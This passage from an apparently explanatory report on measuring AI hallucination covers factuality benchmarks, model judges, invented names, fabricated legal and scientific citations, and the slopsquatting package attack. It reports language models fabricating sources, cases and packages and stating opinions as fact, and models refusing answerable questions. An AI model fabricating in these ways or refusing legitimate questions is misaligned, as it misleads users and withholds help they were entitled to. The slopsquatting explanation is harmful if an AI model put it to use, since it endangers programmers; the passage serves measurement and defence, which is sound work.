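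The choice of questions matters at least as much as the choice of rate. For their human check, Li and colleagues selected 1,000 questions, again based on how much ChatGPT's answers differed. In later experiments on this subset, ChatGPT's macro rate in biomedicine was 48.8 percent, compared with 14.7 percent on the full set. The model and scoring method were the same, though a different prompt may explain part of the gap.

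### Counting everything unsupported

Min and colleagues use a stricter rule. They asked models for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, and human annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. The annotators marked each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported or irrelevant. A biography's FActScore is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. A model's score is the average over the biographies it wrote, leaving out refusals. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and the search-based chatbot Perplexity 71.5 percent.

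The "not supported" label covers several faults. Min and colleagues looked at 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13. Another seven, such as the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities, were missing from pages that would probably have mentioned them if true. Five were subjective. The last five came from irrelevant statements, annotators' mistakes and an error in Wikipedia.

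One of the subjective statements called the late actor Chadwick Boseman's achievements heroic. Perplexity had copied this opinion from a *Guardian* writer quoted on Wikipedia, without saying whose it was. FActScore therefore penalises opinions stated as fact, but it gives them the same label as a wrong date. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they contain few debatable statements, and they say the method isn't suitable for more contested subjects.

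Irrelevant facts also lower the score. Counting refusals, 64.9 percent of Perplexity's results were supported, 11.1 percent were not supported, 14.8 percent were irrelevant and 9.3 percent were refusals. The published score of 71.5 percent matches these figures only if the irrelevant facts stay in the total. Without them, Perplexity would score about 85 percent and ChatGPT about 65 percent. Perplexity often copied search results that had little to do with the person, so part of its apparent inaccuracy came from irrelevant material.

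SAFE, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia so that it can check answers on other subjects. A model splits the answer into claims, rewrites vague ones, removes any that seem irrelevant to the question, and marks the rest as supported or not supported. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE extracts opinions and personal remarks along with facts. It also turned one sentence about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, two of which called it one of the best museums of its kind, so SAFE would count a single opinion twice. In five test texts, SAFE's relevance filter removed 11 percent of the claims, and more than half of those were relevant.

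Song and colleagues' own method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that describe an event or a state in enough detail for someone to look up, and leaves out advice, fiction and subjective statements. Three human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93 percent of comparisons. VeriScore then enters each claim into Google and gives a judge the titles and snippets of up to ten results.

Before automating the last step, Song and colleagues had people use these search results to judge 320 claims. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and were inconclusive for 135. Because contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged them with the inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" class. The fault rate for this sample is 2.8 percent if only contradictions count and 45 percent if every unsupported claim counts, a much wider gap than in the Messi example. *VeriFastScore*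 (2025), a quicker method, also uses the merged class because it relies on VeriScore's labels.

An inconclusive claim isn't necessarily made up. Song and colleagues rechecked 15 of them by opening the full web pages and running more searches. They confirmed one claim, found weak evidence against another and judged two too vague to check. The other 11 remained unresolved. The automatic judge had marked one claim unsupported because no snippet mentioned both parts of it, stuffed tigers and the Meiji era. The claim, which may well be true, was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before that era began in 1868.

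VeriScore also takes account of how much an answer tells the reader. Its score, F1@K, combines precision, the share of extracted claims that the evidence supports, with a form of recall. If an answer has $S$ supported claims out of $C$ extracted ones, then

$$P=\frac{S}{C},\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$K$ is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. An answer with no supported claims scores 0. In the Messi biography, 6 of the 9 claims are supported ($S=6$, $C=9$), so precision is 0.67. The score is 0.80 if $K=6$ and 0.57 if $K=12$.

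Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers from all the models they compare, so adding several long-winded models would lower the biography's score even if its text didn't change. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of *supported* claims instead. Scores from the two papers aren't comparable even if the models and questions are the same.

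Because VeriScore drops opinions, it doesn't penalise a model for harmless advice, but it also can't detect an opinion stated as fact. A model could fill half of a biography of Messi with praise and keep the same precision.

### Counting two faults separately

HalluHard, a benchmark by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, comes closer to separating fabrication from misreporting. It has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-ups. Its judge checks whether a cited source exists and whether the source supports what the model says about it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, on the research questions.

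| Fault | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| The cited source doesn't exist | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| The source doesn't support the content | 83.9% | 29.5% |

The Decoder concludes that search mainly reduces errors in references. Those errors did fall more in proportion, by 82 percent compared with 65 percent for unsupported content, but unsupported content fell by more percentage points. Even with search, about three in ten of the checked claims lacked support, and a single hallucination rate would have hidden the fact that most of these can't have been due to nonexistent sources.

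### Short answers

Other tests ask for a single fact per question, which avoids the difficulty of splitting up an answer. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) has 4,326 such questions, and Google's SimpleQA Verified (2025) is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 of them. Each question has one reference answer, and a grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used the same approach with 6,000 harder questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. They told models to answer only if confident, and added a category for partly correct answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply saying that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

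A plain accuracy score rewards guessing, so Jackson and colleagues subtract wrong answers from right ones. With $c$ correct, $p$ partly correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ unanswered questions, the main score and the hallucination rate are

$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}\qquad\qquad\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports an accuracy of 57 percent and a hallucination rate of 86 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Out of every 100 questions, the model got 57 fully right and gave wrong answers to 86 percent of the other 43, or about 37 questions.

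The Decoder also writes that GPT-5.5 "frequently fabricates answers", which the test can't show. To answer one of Jackson and colleagues' questions, a model must name a 2020 decision by the Privy Council, a British court, on damages in contract law. Naming a real case from another year would be a factual error and making up a case name would be fabrication, but the grader marks both answers incorrect. It only compares the response with the reference answer and doesn't check whether the named case exists, which could separate the two. Benchmarks with questions about invented items test fabrication more directly.

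### Results in October 2026

Jackson and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In October 2026, the company released a new version of the test that leaves out the questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, this version has 3,000 questions, and models answer each one once, without web search or other tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the leaders on each measure.

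| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

The labels "max" and "xhigh" are settings for how much effort the model puts into an answer. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 percent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so by the formulas above it answered about 22 percent incorrectly. Its hallucination rate was therefore nearly 70 percent, although it was the most accurate model. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it answered about 59 percent correctly and only 5 percent incorrectly. It came first because, when it didn't give a correct answer, it usually gave no answer rather than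 a wrong one.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate but isn't among the top three on net score, which means it got fewer than half of the questions right. In the previous version of the test, recorded in an earlier copy of the results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. It is a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost every question.

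Models have improved a lot on these questions. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Shortly before the new version came out, GPT-6 Astra led the old version with 44. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, since removing easy questions lowered most of them. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the new results, because across 86 models the average score on the questions Artificial Analysis has published was within 0.2 points of the average on the private ones.

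The results show how often a model that has been warned not to guess still gives a wrong short answer to a difficult question. They don't show how often this happens in normal use, where questions are usually easier, many chatbots can search the web and few users give such a warning. They also don't measure overclaiming, because an answer that is only a date or a name can't exaggerate a finding or present an opinion as fact.

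### How reliable model judges are

Grading a short answer is fairly easy because the judge is given the correct answer. The judge of a long answer has to rely on whatever evidence it has. To measure how much that evidence matters, Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge the atomic facts that people had already checked, first from memory and then with passages from Wikipedia.

| Biographies written by | Human score | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with passages |
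|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| Perplexity | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

ChatGPT accepted a large share of the unsupported facts when it judged them from memory. This is a reason to be cautious about HaluEval 2.0, because its judge, GPT-4, also worked from memory, although GPT-4 was a stronger model and could answer "unknown". ChatGPT did much better when it was given the passages, but most of its remaining mistakes were approvals of unsupported facts.

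Min and colleagues report an error of less than 2 percent for their automatic scoring. This figure compares the average human score with the average automatic score, so wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out, and it doesn't mean that 98 percent of the verdicts were right. The figure also depends on choosing the better of two automatic judges for each model. One judge, a combined method based on Llama, came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but was off by 9.9 for Perplexity. Someone testing a new model won't know in advance which judge suits it, and Min and colleagues recommend trying both.

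When most claims are true, a judge can also agree with people often without being good at detecting false ones. In Li and colleagues' human check, GPT-4's verdicts matched the annotators' for 92.7 percent of science statements and 93.9 percent of open-domain ones. On the same questions, GPT-4 marked as false an average of 6.4 percent of the statements in ChatGPT's science answers and 17.9 percent of those in its open-domain answers. If the annotators found similar shares, a judge that called everything true would have matched them about 94 percent of the time in science and 82 percent in the open domain. This rough estimate suggests that the science figure is very weak evidence that GPT-4 can detect false statements.

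Judges have particular trouble telling a contradicted claim from one with no evidence either way. When Song and colleagues asked models to choose among three verdicts (supported, contradicted or inconclusive), the models did worse than with two. Human annotators found the three-way task manageable, and all three agreed on 82 percent of the 50 claims they all labeled. A newer judge such as GPT-5 will probably interpret the search results better, but it can't use evidence the search didn't return.

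An evaluation can miss an overclaim if it splits a sentence into separate claims before checking them. One of Song and colleagues' examples says that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Splitting this into "Norris won the championship" and "Norris has a reputation as one of the best" produces two claims that a search could support, but drops the claim that the victory strengthened his reputation. VeriScore keeps such sentences whole and requires support for every part, but Song and colleagues found that these long claims are likely to be judged inconclusive. The score then can't distinguish an exaggerated causal claim from an invented championship.

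Neither Min and colleagues nor Song and colleagues tested their judges on overclaims separately, so their accuracy figures don't show how reliably a judge would notice that a claim covers all adults when the trial enrolled only people over 50. Zyskind's results, described earlier, are more encouraging, since his models rejected most of the false claims about earlier research when they checked the papers separately. But those models had a specific paper to examine and a narrow question about it. Search snippets often leave out who took part in a trial and how long it lasted, and a judge needs those details to recognise an exaggerated scope.

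## Invented people, books, cases and software

Courts number their decisions, libraries index journal articles, and programming languages have public lists of software packages. Where such a list is nearly complete, researchers can look up whether an item exists, so they can measure fabrication more exactly than in ordinary prose. Some researchers ask a model about items they have invented and see whether it treats them as real. Others look up every case, article or program that a text mentions.

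### Foils and real items

Psychologists tested people with invented items long before anyone tested chatbots this way. "The Over-Claiming Technique" (2003), by Delroy Paulhus and three colleagues, describes a questionnaire in which people rate how familiar they are with 150 names and terms. One in five is a foil, an item the psychologists made up. The physical sciences list, for example, includes the real terms "photon" and "plate tectonics" and the foil "cholarine". Despite the technique's name, a model that explains what "cholarine" means is fabricating rather than overclaiming.

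The questionnaire needs real items as well as invented ones, because a person who denied knowing anything would get a perfect score on the invented ones. Suppose a researcher asks three models about 100 real and 100 invented people.

| Model | Real people described | Invented people described | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90 | 40 | 1.53 |
| Cautious | 70 | 16 | 1.52 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

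Counting only the invented people puts the third model first, although it is useless. Paulhus and colleagues avoided this with a measure from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for judging how well radar operators tell aircraft from noise:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of real items that the model describes and $F$ is the share of invented ones. The function $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. For the bold model, $d'=1.28-(-0.25)=1.53$. If a model treats real and invented items alike, $d'$ is 0, whether it describes all of them or none. (The formula has no value at shares of exactly 0 or 1, so researchers first adjust those slightly.)

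The cautious model describes fewer than half as many invented people as the bold one, but its $d'$ is almost the same, so it is no better at telling real people from invented ones. It fabricates less because it declines to answer more often. A developer could get the same drop in fabrication by making the bold model decline more often, but it would then also refuse 20 more questions about real people.

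A foil test measures only whether a model recognises what exists, so the bold model receives full credit for describing 90 real people even if it gets half their birthdays wrong.

### What 13 models did with invented names

*HalluLens*, the benchmark with the narrow definition of hallucination discussed earlier, includes a foil test called NonExistentRefusal, which uses made-up names. Bang and colleagues made 8,000 of the names by swapping words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then checked that the results, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", weren't in the source lists. For another 1,950, they had language models brainstorm names for businesses, events and products, then dropped any that a web search found. Models often recognised names they had invented, so the researchers had two models propose names and a third combine them.

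Each model answered questions about the names in ten different wordings, such as "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" Another model judged whether each answer treated the thing as real, and it matched human judgements about 95 percent of the time. A model's false acceptance rate is the share of invented things that it treats as real.

NonExistentRefusal contains no real items, but other parts of *HalluLens* test models on subjects from Wikipedia and record how often they refuse to answer. The table shows both sets of results for six of the 13 models, all from 2024.

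| Model | Accepted swapped names | Accepted brainstormed names | Refused short questions on real subjects | Refused long questions on real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% | 22.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 14.8% | 20.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
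| Mistral Nemo | 90.9% | 76.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the second-lowest average false acceptance rate of the 13 models. But it also refused five of every six short questions about real subjects, so it probably did well on the foils largely because it was reluctant to answer in general. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B refused short questions equally often, yet Claude 3 Sonnet accepted five times as many of the swapped names. Since caution can't explain that gap, it suggests that Llama 3.1 405B was better at recognising which names it had never seen. GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo almost never refused questions about real subjects, but Mistral Nemo accepted four times as many brainstormed names as GPT-4o.

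The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions don't match. A short question might ask which rank a film reached in a critics' poll, and a model that refuses to answer may still know the film. Bang and colleagues also found that Google's Gemma models refused to describe any medicine, real or invented, so their low false acceptance rate on that part of the test isn't evidence that they recognised which medicines were invented.

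All 13 models did worse on the swapped names than on the brainstormed ones. (One passage in the paper reverses this result, but the paper's table is unambiguous.) Both halves of a swapped name come from real names, so a model has something familiar to build on. When asked about the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei", a Claude model described it as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was all it could confidently provide. The judge was right to count such answers as acceptances, because the cautious ending doesn't withdraw the claim that the plant exists.

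A few of the swapped names may happen to be real. The researchers checked species names against a database but did not search the web for them. The database has some 145,000 records, while biologists have described around two million species. Still, a handful of accidental matches would barely change a rate of 60 percent. Leakage is a greater threat to foil tests. Once somebody publishes a list of foils, the names enter the web and later the training data, as bixonimania did, so Bang and colleagues generate new names for every run.

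### Pairing each foil with a real question

UnknownBench, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests models on real items as well as invented ones. It has about 13,200 questions in three sets, each with both answerable and unanswerable questions. In one set, the unanswerable questions ask about concepts with invented names. In another, they replace a noun with an invented concept. In the third, they assume a nonexistent relation between real things, so this set tests false premises rather than invented items.

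Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, ran the benchmark on versions of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. They were comparing ways of training a model to stay within what it knows. They cut each set so that half its questions were answerable, and they published two figures for each version: recall ($R$), the share of unanswerable questions that it refused, and precision ($P$), the share of its refusals that were on unanswerable questions. With equal halves, the share of *answerable* questions it refused follows from these:

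$$\text{false refusal rate}=\frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}$$

The table compares ordinary training with the method that refused most, Recall Rewrite.

| Questions | Training | Refused when unanswerable | Refused when answerable | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concepts | Ordinary | 43.9% | 11.7% | 56.4 |
| Invented concepts | Recall Rewrite | 66.3% | 26.6% | 68.8 |
| Noun replaced | Ordinary | 50.7% | 24.2% | 58.0 |
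| Noun replaced | Recall Rewrite | 79.1% | 47.3% | 69.9 |
| False premise | Ordinary | 56.6% | 11.5% | 67.4 |
| False premise | Recall Rewrite | 64.1% | 22.5% | 68.7 |

After ordinary training, the model answered more than half of the questions about invented concepts. Recall Rewrite reduced that to a third but more than doubled false refusals. The difference between the rates of correct and false refusals rose from about 32 to 40 points on invented concepts and from 27 to 32 on replaced nouns, so the model got somewhat better at telling which questions to refuse. On false premises the difference fell from 45 to 42 points, so there the model had only become more cautious.

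Becker and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off but note that Recall Rewrite has the best F1 score on all three sets. F1 is a poor measure here because it rewards a model for refusing everything, even when the test pairs real items with invented ones. A model that refused every question would have a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 50 percent, for an F1 of 66.7. That is higher than the score for ordinary training on two of the three sets and within about three points of Recall Rewrite's score on all three.

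The researchers trained these versions on fewer than 3,500 example conversations, very few by commercial standards, so the rates are not reliable estimates for leading chatbots. The trade-off is more likely to apply to those chatbots, because when a model can't reliably identify what it knows, reducing one kind of mistake raises the risk of the other.

### Software that doesn't exist

Foil tests put the invented name into the question, but with software, researchers can wait for the model to invent one. Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that programmers download from a public index (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). If a package isn't in the index, the usual command for installing it fails, so a missing entry is close to proof that the model made the name up.

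Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code for "We Have a Package for You!" (2024), then looked up every software package the models recommended. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages from commercial models and 21.7 percent of those from open models didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names in total. These percentages are true error rates because the researchers chose the prompts in advance and checked every name, not just the suspicious ones. The models are now at least two years old, and newer ones may do much better.

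Anyone can register an unused package name, so an attacker who notices that models keep recommending a package that doesn't exist can publish harmful code under that name and wait for people to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attack works only if models repeat the same invented names, which they often do. Spracklen and colleagues took a sample of prompts that had led to invented names and reran each one ten times. In those reruns, 43 percent of the names came back every time, and 39 percent never did.

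In a harmless demonstration, a researcher at Lasso Security registered an empty package called "huggingface-cli", a name that models kept recommending. Lasso counted more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The name sounds right because Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offers a command-line tool under a different package name.

Once an attacker has registered the name, looking it up in the index no longer reveals the fabrication. Planted evidence likewise kept a search of the medical literature from exposing bixonimania as an invention, although its inventor wanted people to notice. To catch a planted package, a programmer has to check who published it and when, not just whether it is in the index. The 5.2 percent is also a minimum, because some of the packages that Spracklen and colleagues found in the index may have been there only because somebody had already registered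 an invented name.

### People, books and quotations in print

There is no public register of people to check a name against, but an employer can confirm who works for it. In June 2026 Techdirt, a technology blog, listed five people whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted in the previous two months as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. None of them exists. Readers would have had trouble noticing, because the names are ordinary ("Sarah Chen", "Emma Rodriguez") and the organisation is real. Someone checking the quotes claim by claim might also accept much of what they said, since a reasonable view about police cameras can be attributed to an invented person.

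In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books. Ten of them didn't exist, although the list credited them to real novelists. The freelance writer who compiled it said he had used AI and hadn't checked the results. Invented quotations have also reached print, including in Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*.

Such cases show that invented items get past writers and editors, but not how often, because the press doesn't report on reading lists where every book is real.

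### Court filings

The largest collection of caught fabrications is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Robert (2026) put the total at 2,334 on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, an interview with Charlotin for the ABA Journal. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for the United Kingdom, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

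Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody had relied on material an AI system made up. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he calls a judgement call. He leaves out fake citations that no court discussed. Most entries involve invented cases, but one concerns a Brazilian lawyer whom an electoral court fined after he filed a fable he had co-written with ChatGPT.

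Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 ruling on fake opinions, lists ten items of fabricated case law, one of false quotation and seven of misrepresented case law. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the citations, the lawyers who had cited the cases submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more fake citations. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, partly because the lawyers had defended the cases instead of withdrawing them.

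In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, another federal lawsuit in New York, 14 of the 60 cases a lawyer cited did not exist, and the judge entered a default judgment, so the client lost without a trial. That is 23 percent of the citations, but the figure covers only one lawyer's filings, which became known because they were so bad.

Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports a breakdown of 3,609 such errors by the company LawDistrict. Invented cases made up 53 percent, misdescribed real cases 26 percent and false quotations 20 percent. Under the judge's narrow definition in *Jimenez-Fogarty*, only the invented cases would clearly count as fabricated citations. False quotations are also fabrications, and including them brings the share to about 73 percent. A headline count of "hallucinations" therefore overstates how much of the material was made up,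 because it includes the misdescribed real cases.

The records also contain little information about particular AI systems. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database file on 12 October and found 587 American entries that involved lawyers. Only 117 of these include the AI tool's name. ChatGPT appears most often, as one would expect of the most widely used chatbot, and about 30 to 40 entries list products designed for lawyers. "ChatGPT" could mean any model that OpenAI has offered in it since 2022, so those entries group together models with very different error rates. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 American entries, and they are probably more likely than lawyers to use a free chatbot and less able to check what it writes.

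### Whether court cases are declining

Charlotin's figures for 2026 appear to show a decline. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools.

But late additions could explain much of the drop. The November figures imply that 1,406 of the cases date from before April 2026. If the second quarter's 435 were spread evenly, courts had decided about 1,630 of the cases by 17 May. The database listed only 1,455 at that point, so about 175 were missing, either because Charlotin hadn't found them or because nobody had published them. If a similar number were missing in November, and most were recent, the count of 117 could more than double, which would put the fourth quarter at around the pace of the first.

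The smaller decline between the first and third quarters may be real, but better models are only one possible reason. After three years of news coverage, lawyers may be checking their citations more often. Judges may also be less likely to write about a problem they see regularly. And if models now misdescribe real cases more often than they invent them, courts will notice fewer of the errors, because looking up the case name won't expose them.

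### The missing denominator

Nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI, so the count of cases can't be turned into a rate. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) described the 719 cases then in the database as a tiny share of American litigation. Charlotin similarly told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many. But many filings don't involve AI, so dividing by all litigation understates the risk for somebody who uses it.

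Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that more than a third of the complaints its researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026 showed signs of AI drafting, compared with almost none in 2022. The estimate depends heavily on the detector. One detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. To calibrate their method, the researchers used filings from Charlotin's database as examples of text that AI must have helped write. People who check their drafts carefully are unlikely to be in that database, so the method may miss them.

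Testing legal research tools directly shows how often they hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who put legal questions to commercial tools that retrieve documents before answering. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions. That figure also includes misstatements of the law and citations to real cases that didn't support the answer, so the rate of invented cases must have been lower. Court records can't be compared with this figure, because a lawyer may ask a tool dozens of questions for one filing, discard most of the answers and check the rest.

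### References in scientific papers

Audits of scientific papers avoid part of the problem by choosing the papers first and then checking their references. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University published one in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. The Polish news report *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (Spider's Web, 2026) describes the method. The team took 500,000 papers from January 2023 to March 2026 in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computer science, and checked 21.6 million references that had a DOI, a permanent identifier for articles. A program compared each cited title with those in publication databases and flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers.

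Two experts then examined a random sample of 400 flagged references and confirmed that 85.8 percent were fictitious. At that rate, about 970 of the 1,135 flagged references are fictitious, or roughly one in every 22,000 references checked. The rate is higher when counted by paper. Suspect references appeared in 6.3 of every 10,000 papers in 2023, 15.4 in 2025 and 23 in the first quarter of 2026, or one paper in 435.

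Over a third of the suspect references were in just 27 papers, each of which had at least five. Their authors may have pasted in whole bibliographies from a chatbot rather than asking it for a single missing reference.

The audit probably misses many inventions, since the program skipped any reference without a DOI. This may also distort the comparison between fields. Physics had the highest rate, 25.6 per 10,000 papers, and computer science had 11.1, although computer scientists were early users of language models. They cite many conference papers and preprints, often without a DOI.

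The team estimates that about 8,500 of the roughly 7 million papers in these fields from the same period contain at least one fictitious reference. The raw share of flagged papers was 619 in 500,000, which would give about 8,700 in 7 million, so the estimate seems to make little or no allowance for the one flag in seven that the experts didn't confirm. A figure nearer 7,500 would be more cautious, though it would still leave out references without a DOI.

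An earlier Columbia audit covered medicine and the life sciences. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that the audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, found fabricated references in one of every 277 papers indexed in PubMed during the first seven weeks of that year, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The rate rose tenfold, compared with less than fourfold in the physical sciences.

Neither rise proves that an AI system wrote the references. Authors also copy wrong details from each other's bibliographies, and paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made articles, have long had reasons to pad their reference lists. But these practices existed before 2023 and would have had to spread very quickly to account for a tenfold increase in three years. Some authors have also confirmed that AI made up their references. Korea JoongAng Daily describes a South Korean research institute's paper,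 about an AI agent that acted as a biotechnology specialist, with 11 references that AI had made up. The researchers withdrew it soon after publication.

Retraction figures are a worse measure than these audits because they depend on who complains and how a journal responds. They also mix different faults, such as invented references and irrelevant ones. The same newspaper reports that a retracted study of China's space industry had errors in 17 of about 40 references. One of these was a Chinese policy document on eye health, which exists but has nothing to do with space.

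### Fewer inventions by models, more in papers

The latest models seem to invent references far less often than earlier ones. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, summarising a report in *Nature*, describes an analysis of 50 behaviours that researchers had attributed to language models between late 2022 and late 2025. The analysts gave the original prompts to 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had mostly disappeared, and newer models never or almost never cited a nonexistent academic source. The analysis was published in a blog post and was not peer reviewed. Its prompts were already public, so developers could have trained their models on them.

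Topaz responded that invented references in papers have nevertheless increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. The two findings are compatible. The number of invented sources that somebody catches, $C$, is roughly a product:

$$C=N\times r\times m\times d$$

$N$ is the number of documents that people write with a model's help, $r$ is the share of drafts in which the model invents a source, $m$ is the share of those that the author fails to correct, and $d$ is the share of the uncorrected ones that a checker detects. If $N$ triples and $r$ halves, $C$ still rises by 50 percent. Papers also take months to write, review and publish, so the references that appeared in early 2026 came largely from models from 2025 or earlier.

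$d$ stays fairly steady in the audits because the same program checks every paper. In court it depends on people, and opposing lawyers have far more reason to look up every citation now than in early 2023, when few had heard of a chatbot inventing a case. Part of the growth in Charlotin's database since then must come from that extra checking, and we can't use the court records to separate it from growth in fabrication.

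## Why models fabricate and overclaim

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining, the stage in which developers fit a model to a large body of text, makes fabricated answers likely, and that the usual ways of scoring models then discourage developers from removing them. Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

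### Facts that pretraining doesn't supply

Kalai and colleagues start with a task that looks easier than writing, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors. The other half are errors picked evenly at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. They prove that a base model, meaning one with no training after pretraining, satisfies

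$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration by comparing the shares of the model's output and of the training text that consist of statements the model rates above the threshold.

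The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. Each false statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but a model that misjudges a false statement has given it a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model writes it more than twice as often as it appears in the test. True statements that the model rates too low have a similar effect, because a calibrated model gives the missing probability to other unlikely statements, nearly all of which are false.

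Suppose a text mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often in the long run. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so $|V|=1{,}000$ and $|E|=364{,}000$. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays, and for the other 200 people it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each of those dates gets a probability of 1 in 365,000, just under the threshold, so the model misjudges the 200 true birthdays it never learned and gets everything else right. They make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, which gives $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}=0.10$. The model is calibrated, so $\delta=0$ and

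$$\text{err}\ge 2\times0.10-\frac{1{,}000}{364{,}000}-0\approx0.197$$

The model's actual error rate is $0.2\times\tfrac{364}{365}\approx0.199$, barely above the minimum.

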